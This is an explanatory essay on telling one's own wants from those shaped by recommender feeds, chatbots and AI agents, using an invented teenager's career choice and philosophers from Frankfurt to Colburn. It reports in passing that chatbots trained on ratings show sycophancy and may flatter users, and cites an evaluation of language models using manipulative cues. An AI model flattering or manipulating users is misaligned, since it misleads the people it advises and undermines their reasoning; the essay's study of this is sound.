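# Telling Your Own Wants from What an AI System Recommends

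## What it means to want something yourself, and where AI comes in

Software now influences how people form their wants. Recommendation feeds select the videos and posts people see, chatbots answer questions about careers, money and relationships, and AI agents compare and buy products. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether wants formed this way are people's own, and about how to tell.

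An invented case shows the difficulty. Mira is 17 and has said since she was 14 that she will train as a nurse. Over one winter her video feed fills with graphic design videos that show posters, redrawn logos and students at their desks. She watches most of them. In spring she talks to a chatbot several times about her plans and describes some posters she made for a school play. The chatbot replies that she seems to have an eye for design and helps her compare courses. By summer she wants to apply for a course in graphic design instead of nursing.

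Nothing in that history settles whether Mira herself wants design or has been led to it. She may have lingered on the first clip because she already cared about design, and the feed happened to match an interest nobody around her had noticed. Or perhaps anyone who sees four hundred cheerful clips about one way of life will start to want it. Her wish to be a nurse has a history too (an aunt in the profession, a kind nurse on her grandmother's ward), and nobody thinks that makes it fake. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Etienne Brown (2025) points out that people have long chosen jobs, colleges and partners on the advice of others, and that those choices help make them who they are. So influence alone can't be what makes a want foreign to the person who has it, though it is hard to say what does.

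### Urges, preferences, values and choices

A want, in the broad sense, is any pull towards an outcome, which philosophers mostly call a desire. The slightest wants are urges, such as Mira's urge at midnight to watch one more clip, which is gone by morning. A preference ranks one option above another, as when she ranks the design course above the nursing course. Both her actions and her words can show a preference, and they may disagree. A value is a principle she uses to judge many different situations, so it lasts longer and applies more widely. One of Mira's might be that work should help people in trouble. A choice is an act, such as entering one of the courses on her application form.

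A person's preferences, values and choices often don't match. Mira might prefer design but choose nursing because her parents will pay for nothing else. She might still value usefulness but drop nursing because she decides that design is useful too, since hospitals need legible signs. Her ranking of the two courses can also change while everything she cares about stays the same. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells her that student nurses work night shifts, which she has always dreaded, and she reverses her ranking because of this new information. A preference shift, by contrast, is a change in the want itself that no new fact explains. Anyone who asks whether AI systems change what people want has to distinguish the two cases.

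### Autonomy and its parts

Questions like Mira's are about autonomy, which means governing one's own life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency, both of which depend on competence. Authenticity is having values and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

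If Mira's parents forbade the design course, they would take away some of her agency. If she could not read a table of fees, or put her phone down long enough to compare two courses, she would lack competence. Most of the argument is about authenticity, which is whether the wish to study design is her own. Competence matters here too, because a person who can't weigh reasons is badly placed to judge her own motives.

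The definition leaves the main problem open because it doesn't explain what "genuinely one's own" means. Manipulation and deception are clear ways to lose authenticity, but nobody lied to Mira, and it is far from obvious that anyone manipulated her.

### Feeds, advisers and agents

AI systems can influence wants through three channels, which work in different ways. One is the feed, which runs on a recommender system, software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicted reactions. A feed influences wants through what it exposes the user to. Mira saw less and less about nursing in her feed, though she never saw an argument against it there.

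An AI adviser is a chatbot that someone uses for guidance on a personal decision. It can offer reasons, frame the options and ask Mira what she liked about hospitals, and she can argue back. An AI agent carries out the task itself. If Mira told one to find her a course, it could shortlist four, fill in the forms and pay a deposit. This is delegation, which means letting another person or system make or carry out a choice. Mira first considers the question after the agent has answered it, so the worry is more that she never forms a want than that the agent changes one.

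### How a feed ranks

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the common design of feeds from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe four stages:

- **Moderation.** Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place.
- **Candidate generation.** The system cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that might plausibly interest this user. Apps that show many posts from strangers often do this with a smaller, cheaper version of the main prediction model.
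- **Ranking.** Each candidate gets a score, and the system sorts the candidates from highest to lowest.
- **Re-ranking.** The system adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole. Instagram, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author in its Explore view.

The ranking stage matters most for Mira. For every candidate, models estimate how likely she is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long she will look at it (the "dwell time"). They draw mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts, so a forecast about Mira is largely a forecast about people who have behaved like her. A formula then turns the estimates into one number. Brown reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues, in which P stands for probability:

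Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Suppose two posts reach this stage. In one, a nurse and a designer describe an ordinary working week. In the other, a former student shouts from a parked car that nursing school destroyed her. Mira is trying to make a careful decision and, if asked, would say she wants more posts like the first and none like the second. The table gives invented estimates for both posts, with each term's contribution to the score in brackets. The formula doesn't specify a unit for dwell time, so the table uses minutes.

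| Term | Weight | Working week | Car rant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | +1 | 0.20 (+0.20) | 0.10 (+0.10) |
| Comment | +3 | 0.02 (+0.06) | 0.15 (+0.45) |
| Share | +10 | 0.02 (+0.20) | 0.08 (+0.80) |
| Dwell time | +4 | 0.50 (+2.00) | 0.75 (+3.00) |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 (−0.06) | 0.02 (−0.12) |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.05 (−0.35) |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 (−0.20) | 0.10 (−1.00) |
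| **Score** | | **2.20** | **2.88** |

The rant ranks first, although Mira is twice as likely to "like" the other post. The extra fifteen seconds she is expected to spend looking at the rant add a full point to its score, and without them it would rank second. The penalties also affect the ranking. If the estimate for clickbait had been 0.17 instead of 0.10, the rant would have scored 2.18 and dropped to second place. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, but the formula has no term for whether Mira would endorse her own viewing.

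Real weights differ from these and change over time. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that X's 2023 system gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. They also distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is the platform's judgment. Because the formula adds its terms, a high forecast for one reaction can make up for a low forecast for another, which is how the rant made up for its shortage of likes.

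In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code backwards from the user's screen. The code gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, and Grok, the company's language model, now helps moderate, label and rank them. They found 13 points at which the public code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, so users cannot always learn from the code why a particular post appeared. Meta has said that it is also merging language models with its recommenders, so feeds and chatbots may become harder to tell apart than they are in Mira's case.

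### What a click shows

Engagement ranking relies on an idea from economics called revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. There is a decent case for it, because people like to describe themselves well and can claim a preference without acting on it. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger at every meal. Similarly, if Mira said in a survey that she prefers documentaries, her viewing record might be better evidence of what she prefers.

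A person orders and pays for a burger, but feeds also infer preferences from much slighter acts. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two kinds, or even though he thinks this kind is a waste of time and would rather have the one he skipped. He may think both are a waste of time and want something else. He may have hate-watched the video, or he may not have watched it because his spouse started talking to him. The log records the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers can't infer a person's preferences from their actions. For example, someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack.

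Evidence from X suggests that the gap is real. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. They found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them.

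In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values and collected two feeds from each, one with posts from accounts the person followed and one selected by X's software. Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the posts that the software was more likely to amplify tended to run against them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the mismatch showed up in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to count heavily in the ranking. People replied to posts that angered them, and the software then showed them more such posts. The study is observational and its data date from autumn 2024. Still, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the system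 had once favoured replies and that angry replies had brought people more posts of the same kind. He said that the company has since changed this.

So behaviour is evidence of a want, but how strong that evidence is depends on the behaviour. In this study, following an account, which is a fairly deliberate act, tracked people's values, while replying angrily did not. Joe Edelman, of the School for Social Design, concludes that people may well know best and have wise values, but that their revealed preferences don't settle what those values are. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) observes that, on the dominant account, recommender systems estimate people's preferences and then serve them. That account justifies what platforms do only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

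### How ratings shape a chatbot

Chatbots get much of their manner from a different signal, people's ratings of replies. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces fluent writing but not reliably useful answers. Raters then read two replies to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a second model, called a reward model, which scores any reply. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so raters would pick A about 73% of the time if it led by one point. Developers then train the chatbot further so that its replies score higher. They also use other signals, including written principles, AI graders and tasks with checkable answers.

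People who mark the better of two replies choose more deliberately than people who pause on a video, but they usually judge after one reading and do not have to live with the advice. Bengio and colleagues note that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend, and that general-purpose AI systems often display sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. When the chatbot told Mira that she had an eye for design, that may have been a fair response to what she said about her posters. It may also have been the kind of sentence that raters reward, and she could not tell from the words alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the underlying assumption that people's preferences adequately represent their values, which it calls the dominant assumption in efforts to make AI systems act on human values.

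### Five views

There are five competing views on cases like Mira's. On the first, a want is her own if she endorses it, which includes wanting to have it. On the second, it is her own if it formed in the right way. The third is that people gain wants of their own by choosing for themselves. The fourth is that there is often no finished want to protect, because people form many preferences only when they face a choice. The fifth is that AI advice can help people find out what they want. The views differ on whether a want's history still matters once a person approves of it, whether the want existed before anyone asked, and whether helping people choose leaves them weaker or better informed.

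## View one: a want is your own if you endorse it

On this view, Mira's wish to study design is her own if she endorses it on reflection. Where the wish came from and how strong it is don't matter. The view explains the familiar experience of wanting something while wishing you didn't. At midnight Mira wants to watch another clip, but she also wants to be someone who could put the phone down.

### Wanting to want

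The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built this account from a few definitions in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as Mira's desire to watch another clip. People usually have several at once, and Frankfurt calls the one that moves a person to act the person's "will." A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll.

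Some second-order desires are little more than curiosity. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving felt like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may even make sure he can't. A second-order volition is stronger because it is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. A student has one if she wants to act on her desire to concentrate rather than on her other desires.

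Frankfurt shows what such volitions add by comparing three addicts who have the same physical dependence and all end up taking the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, though it never does. By siding with that desire he identifies with it, which makes it more truly his own, and he withdraws from the craving. So he can sensibly say that he took the drug against his will, although the craving was in his own mind. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", feels the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. A third, the willing addict, is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

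The unwilling addict's strongest desire is therefore the one that is least his own. Frankfurt requires only that people take a side. They don't need good reasons for it, and may even choose it capriciously. Mira on a bad night is a mild case of the unwilling addict.

### Wholeheartedness and caring

In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) treats identification as much more ordinary, and as the default. People accept most of their wants without noticing, sometimes gladly and sometimes in weary resignation, while rejecting one takes effort. His example is a sudden desire to kill a son he loves. The desire is real, but he recoils from it. He argues that it gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh, because a desire only presents a person with the problem of whether to accept it.

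A person is wholehearted when she does what she wants, is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, and feels no conflict about this at any higher level. Frankfurt thinks this is as much freedom as anyone can conceive of having. But it is easy to be wholehearted about trivial wants. Someone who idly flicks away a crumb may be entirely willing to be moved by the desire to do so and still not care about it. Caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it, and trying to renew the desire if it starts to fade.

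Mira can apply this view by imagining that her interest in design weakened after a month without the feed. Would she be sorry and try to revive it, or would she not mind?

### Dworkin's extra condition

Gerald Dworkin adapted Frankfurt's account of free will to explain autonomy, and added a safeguard. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) argues that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and the process of identifying meets certain conditions. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, a thesis on Dworkin's work, calls these two requirements authenticity and procedural independence. Authenticity means identifying with one's desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence means that nothing has influenced the identification in a way that makes it alien to the person.

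The safeguard depends on which influences it rules out. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and "unacceptable social conditioning" as examples, and notes that the theory must specify such influences. The word "unacceptable" does little to identify which social conditioning is ruled out.

Vice argues that people can meet both conditions and still not govern their own lives. One of her cases is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who identifies completely with an ideal of loyal service. She concludes that autonomy depends partly on what a person's values are, because some values stop people from questioning the rest. Dworkin has a good reason to avoid judging the content of values in his account. If we can say that Stevens's devotion is not really his, we can say the same of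 a nun's or a soldier's, or of a girl's wish to be a nurse like her aunt.

### Why feeds may work against endorsed wants

Brown applies Frankfurt's account to recommender systems. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions and concentrates on two. Volitional alignment is the match between what people do and the desires they endorse. Self-understanding is knowing what those desires are. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that want, so her life is out of alignment. She also has to recognise this before she can do anything about it, and it may take a colleague's question to make her see it. (Brown thinks feeds sometimes prompt such recognition too.)

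His main charge is that the design of feeds produces misalignment, even if nobody intends it, because feeds learn from signals that don't show whether a person endorses what she watched. If Mira lingers on a video she considers a waste of time, the system offers her more like it. This strengthens a desire she would rather not act on, and each time she gives in, she supplies more evidence that she wants it.

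Brown supports the link with addiction by citing an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is unusually direct evidence of second-order volitions, because people acted in advance to keep themselves from following one of their own desires. But the experiment concerns how long people use their phones. It doesn't show that ranking by engagement selects the wrong posts, because someone could want less of her feed and still be happy with everything in it.

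Brown also overstates his case when he says that second-order desires can't be inferred from behavioural data at all. Setting a limit on phone use is behaviour, and so is choosing which accounts to follow. In the survey of X users, the accounts people chose to follow matched their stated values. A feed could give such deliberate acts more weight.

### Decisions that betray a person's values

A feed can also lead someone to a decision that conflicts with her values without tempting her to do anything she disapproves of. *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* (Karlan, 2024) uses the philosopher David Brink's definition of authenticity as acting on the ideals one reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time. In one of the paper's cases, a hiring manager named Hallie wants to run a fair search. She lets a filtering program cut over 250 applications to 15, and she hires someone good.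 But if the program marked down qualified people for features unrelated to the job, her decision went against her own commitment to fairness, and she had no way to tell. If a human assistant had filtered the applications, she could have asked why those 15 were chosen and rejected a bad answer.

Georgia's case is close to Mira's. She is a graduate student choosing between philosophy and law school, and she wants to see a representative range of opinion before she decides. Unknown to her, some law schools have paid a search company to favour articles that recommend law. Everything she reads is accurate, and she starts preparing for the entrance test. Karlan judges her decision inauthentic because the search didn't meet her own standard for making it.

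In a variant, nobody has paid anyone, and the search engine happens to return the same articles. Karlan does not want to equate ordinary searches with rigged ones, and offers four features that make inauthenticity more likely: the algorithm plays a substantial part without taking over the decision, it is opaque, the problem is complex, and the user knows little about the technology. These are sensible warning signs, and Mira's feed shows all four. But none clearly separates Georgia's two searches, which differ mainly in that someone meant to steer her in one of them.

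Karlan's argument also differs from Frankfurt's in that a person can be wrong about whether a decision is true to her values. Hallie and Georgia may be wholehearted about what they did, but their decisions fall short because of facts they couldn't see. The argument applies less neatly to chatbots, which give reasons when asked. Mira could at least question the advice, although she would have no guarantee that the chatbot's stated reasons were what had produced it.

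### Why trust the higher desire?

If a second-order desire is just another desire, it is unclear why it should determine which wants are the person's own. Gary Watson points out in *Free Agency* (1975) that someone could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. If a third-order desire is required to settle the conflict, a fourth-order desire is required to support the third, and so on without end.

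Frankfurt anticipated this problem and replied that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary because it simply declares that the series of higher-order desires stops. He also argued that if decisive commitment makes a want one's own, the commitment could be to a course of action, and the account would not need orders of desire.

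According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later relied instead on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. This stops the regress, because the absence of resistance isn't a further desire that needs its own backing. But people may also fail to resist because they are tired or have never thought about their motives. The Routledge entry describes a more demanding reply, in which a decision to accept a value is not arbitrary if the person judges that further reflection would confirm it. That judgement can be wrong, but it gives her a reason to stop reflecting.

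Watson replaced higher desires with values, the principles and aims that a person would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good life. She can reject some of them only by relying on others, so they make up the standpoint from which she judges everything else. This seems closer to how people deliberate. Mira is more likely to ask whether design would be a good way to spend her working life than which of her desires should move her. If she concludes that it would, the second-order volition follows. So something like endorsement survives Watson's objection, but it looks more like a judgement about what is worth doing than a desire about a desire.

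### People who endorse nothing in particular

Many people, especially at 17, have never taken a position on most of their wants. Frankfurt judged this harshly in his 1971 paper. He refused to call anyone without second-order volitions a "person", and said that a severe enough conflict among second-order desires destroys someone as a person. One objection, from MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes, is that we would surely still call an adult without such volitions a person. Frankfurt admitted in a footnote that his usage was somewhat arbitrary, and he allowed that adults can be wanton to different degrees.

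His later account avoids the harshness by making acceptance the default, so a want can be Mira's even if she has never examined it. But then almost anything she doesn't resist becomes her own, including two hours of videos she barely noticed. Caring helps here because it separates the wants she would try to keep from those she merely goes along with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain, Dworkin dropped the requirement that people actually identify with their desires and required only that they be able to ask whether they do. That suits teenagers better, but it only establishes whether Mira is capable of autonomy, not which of her wants are her own.

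A person who has thought hard and is still divided is a different case. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises the ideal of wholeheartedness for treating inner harmony as both healthy and ethically best. If Mira still feels drawn to nursing after choosing design, that may only mean that both are worth wanting.

### When someone engineers the endorsement

Suppose a feed keeps Mira scrolling against her wishes, so that she resembles the unwilling addict. Suppose it then shows her hundreds of clips in which admired designers explain that constant scrolling is how creative people learn, until she is glad she does it and would be sorry to stop. She is now wholehearted, and Frankfurt's account counts her want to scroll as her own.

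Frankfurt accepts this kind of result. In the 2004 lectures he says that a person's present effort to define and manage herself is what counts, "not the story of how we came to be" in our situation. Causes outside her control, or blind chance, could produce a will in complete harmony with itself. The argument behind this is strong. Nobody designs her own life from scratch, so if outside causes disqualified a want, nobody would have any wants of their own. Frankfurt adds that people can disown traits they brought on themselves, so causing a trait doesn't make it one's own either.

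He can still blame the manipulator. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he imagines that someone has deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. But he can't say that the manipulation made the want any less the addict's own. This is a serious problem for his view, because it implies that a system that changes both people's wants and their opinion of those wants leaves them freer than one that changes only the wants.

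Frankfurt's earlier definition offered slightly more protection. In 1971 he held that a person's will is free only if she can make a different desire effective, so the willing addict took the drug freely but his will was not free. By 2004 he was describing a will as free when the desire that moves a person agrees with her higher-order volition, and the willing addict seems to meet that description. Under the 1971 definition, whether Mira's will was free would at least depend on whether she could stop scrolling if she came to want to.

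A defender might add that engineered endorsement often collapses when people discover it. If Mira found out why those clips had reached her, she might stop endorsing the habit, and it would then no longer be hers. But that helps only people who find out, and thorough enough manipulation would survive the discovery. Dworkin's condition of procedural independence addresses the case directly because it excludes endorsements produced by manipulation. It therefore makes part of a want's history matter, which is the starting point for theories based on how a want was formed.

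### The verdict on Mira

On Frankfurt's view, Mira's interest in design is her own if she wants it to guide her choice, feels no resistance to it and would try to keep it alive, whatever effect the four hundred clips had on it. The urge to watch one more clip at midnight isn't her own if she wishes she didn't have it. If she can't yet say whether she wants her interest in design or nursing to guide her choice, she hasn't fully made either interest her own, and she may need more time.

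Dworkin would also look at how she came to endorse design, and there the chatbot matters more than the feed. The feed may have given her the want, but she did much of her reflecting in conversation with the chatbot. If the chatbot's praise for her posters was flattery, it influenced the judgement that determines, on this view, whether the want is hers.

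## View two: a want is your own if it was formed in the right way

On the second view, whether Mira's wish to study design is her own depends on how she came to have it. Her approval of the wish isn't enough, because whatever gave her the wish may also have made her approve of it. Philosophers who hold this view agree that some histories disqualify a want, and brainwashing is the standard example. They disagree about what makes a history bad, so a want shaped by a feed or a chatbot can count as her own by one philosopher's test but not by another's.

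### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox sees some grapes he can't reach, tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model for what he called adaptive preferences, which are wants that have adjusted to the options available. Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody fences off the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without them, so his preferences can hardly justify the fence.

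If Mira had failed a chemistry exam she needed for nursing and within a week decided that hospitals were depressing, that would be sour grapes. If she had instead accepted the result and deliberately looked for things to like about design, that would be what Elster calls character planning. He doesn't object to it, although it also adjusts her wants to what she can get.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains the difference between sour grapes and planning. Having causes doesn't distinguish sour grapes, since planning has causes too, and being unconscious doesn't make it suspect, since nobody finds hunger or sleepiness suspect for that reason. The difference may be that in planning, higher-order desires shape lower ones, which would suit Frankfurt's view. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which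 a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. Her reluctance seems more her own than the higher-order desire that condemns it, which is awkward for Frankfurt too.

Mira's real history doesn't fit Elster's pattern well. Nursing was open to her throughout, and the feed changed how much she saw of it, not whether she thought she could do it. Delegating to an AI agent could bring her closer to the pattern. Sarah Raskoff, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, describes people who drift into law and come to prefer it only afterwards, because they are now lawyers. She thinks this arguably leaves them less autonomous than if they had never settled on the career at all, since something outside them decided the question before they could. If an AI agent paid the deposit on a design course and Mira then came to like the idea,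 she would be in much the same position.

### Would she reject how it happened?

John Christman's account asks the person herself to judge the history. His original conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes, make someone autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
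- her lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The condition is partly hypothetical, so Mira need not have noticed anything at the time. We can imagine showing her a recording of the whole winter, with every clip and every pause that the feed learned from. Her interest meets the condition if she would have been content to let it grow that way, but not if she would have put the phone away in November.

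Christman later moved from single desires to a person's basic values and commitments. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) sets out the 2009 version of his view, in which a person must not be "alienated" from a commitment after sustained reflection on how it arose. She is alienated, rather than just lukewarm, if she feels constrained by the commitment, firmly wants to repudiate it, and can't fit it into an acceptable story of her life. Christman chose this test because he thought requiring full endorsement asked too much of ordinary people.

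Quante replies that the new test is too weak if only deep alienation counts, because it then excludes only people who can't present even a minimally settled sense of themselves. If milder alienation also counts, the test is nearly as demanding as wholeheartedness. He would rather treat people as autonomous by default and put the burden of proof on whoever raises a specific challenge. That seems a sensible way to treat a 17-year-old, who shouldn't have to prove that her ambitions are hers before anyone takes them seriously.

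Another difficulty is that Mira would watch the recording with her current tastes, which the winter helped to form, so she might be grateful for the very influence under suspicion. Christman's ban on factors that distort reflection is meant to deal with this, but it works only if we can already identify those factors.

### Ann and Beth

In Alfred Mele's best-known example, two people come to have the same values by different routes. Cyr retells it in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to install Ann's values in Beth and erase everything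 that competes with them. Beth then stays at the office one evening to review a manuscript, which she would never have done before.

Beth now endorses her work exactly as Ann does, so any test based only on their present states of mind must give the same result for both. Yet many people feel that something is wrong with Beth's devotion to philosophy that isn't wrong with Ann's, and only the two women's histories can explain the difference.

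In *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025), Mele requires only that a person lack a certain kind of bad history, not that she have a good one. He supports this with an imaginary woman, Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, she could own her values without having a past. In the bad history Mele describes, a person is responsible for her values, and for years they rule out even wanting to perform a certain act. Then someone suddenly and radically changes those values without her consent. Afterwards she either can't avoid the act or has only the implanted values to help her avoid it.

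Nothing like this happened to Mira. Her interest grew over months, nobody erased her attachment to nursing, and she can still use it to question the new plan. But the feed may still have made her less free, because Mele has described only one of the ways people can lose freedom.

His argument also concerns moral responsibility, which is a separate question from ownership. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* takes the opposite position on responsibility, arguing that how people acquired their values is largely irrelevant to whether we may blame them. Someone could accept that, hold Beth answerable for a careless review, and still say that her new love of reviewing came from the dean.

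### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn gives a more general account of what the bad histories have in common. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values on reflection, and she must be independent. Covert influence destroys that independence. An influence is covert when the explanation for a person's want has to stay hidden from her, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew it.

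Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats at the interval wanting some. Asked why, they talk about how good ice cream is, but an observer would explain it by the frames. Usually the two explanations overlap. A harpist says that playing well matters to him, and anyone explaining his hours of practice would say so too. When they don't overlap at all, Colburn concludes that the person hasn't decided for herself. The fox fails this test because he couldn't keep believing the grapes are sour if he saw that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Character planning passes because the planner is aware of what she is doing.

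The requirement that the explanation *must* stay hidden matters because many influences go unnoticed without being covert. Mira gets hungry because her blood sugar falls, and learning this doesn't make the hunger less real or change what explains it. Crisp's more ordinary example is an advertisement for Pongo Peach cosmetics, which appeals to the buyer's unconscious wish for adventure. If the advert read, "Do you have a sense of adventure? Then use this brand of cosmetics", it would be ridiculous and nobody would buy the product.

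Colburn's test is easy to confuse with asking whether someone would keep a want after learning what caused it. Someone who learns about the flashed frames may still want ice cream, but Colburn says the explanation has then changed, and she now wants it for reasons she can give. So if Mira learned everything about her feed and still wanted to study design, that would be good evidence that the want is hers from then on, but weaker evidence about whether it was hers in the spring.

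*Colburn on covert influences* (2011), a reply in the same journal, denies that Colburn's argument shows anything wrong with wants formed this way. The doubt has some force against his bolder claim in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn, 2015) that satisfying a want contributes to a good life only if the want has no covert explanation. But the cinema audience may enjoy the ice cream as much as anyone. Colburn could answer that the enjoyment benefits them and the satisfied want doesn't, though for ice cream this is a fine distinction. It is easier to accept for a career, where people care more about having decided for themselves.

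### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these stand up to scrutiny. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices, while nudging changes how the options are arranged.

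Other definitions make secrecy essential. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, call manipulation "hidden influence", and their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people decide. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) quotes them as saying that manipulation is distinctive because when we discover it, "we feel played". But many familiar manipulative tactics are open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes nagging someone continually, and making it clear that you will sulk or withdraw your friendship if she chooses wrongly. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples defeat the definitions based on hiddenness and on bypassing reason, and it also rejects the leading alternative, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery.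 Akbulut and colleagues' working definition is adequate for Mira's case, but the debate over how to define manipulation is unsettled.

This view sorts most everyday influences sensibly. It counts an advertisement that gives a coat's price and fabric as persuasion, and the Pongo Peach advertisement as manipulation. A friend who tells Mira she would make a better nurse than designer is offering an opinion she can question, and the friend usually loses nothing if Mira ignores it. Upbringing is harder to sort, because parents shape a child's wants long before she can weigh reasons. So bypassing reason can't be a fault in itself, or everyone's childhood would count as manipulation. Dworkin, whom Colburn quotes, wanted to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that "promote and improve them". Good parents bypass a small child's reasoning partly so that she will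 later reason well, even if she then disagrees with them.

Manipulation can wrong someone without leaving her worse off. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to subvert her reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result is bad for her. A chatbot that tricked Mira into a course she went on to love would cause only process harm. Their nine experiments, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, suggest that the distinction matters in practice, because how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. Klenk and Hancock (2019) similarly argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that experiments are needed to find out whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy, because the definition of manipulation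 doesn't settle it.

### Testing a feed and a chatbot

Mira knows that software chooses her videos, but not which of her pauses it learned from, or that nursing was gradually disappearing from them. On Colburn's account, whether these details had to be hidden for the process to work matters more than whether they were hidden. Some of the clips showed her what designers do all day, and she could cite that as her reason for wanting the job. Others may have worked by surrounding design with attractive, cheerful people. She wouldn't give that as her reason for choosing a career, and it would sound as silly as the Pongo Peach slogan if she did.

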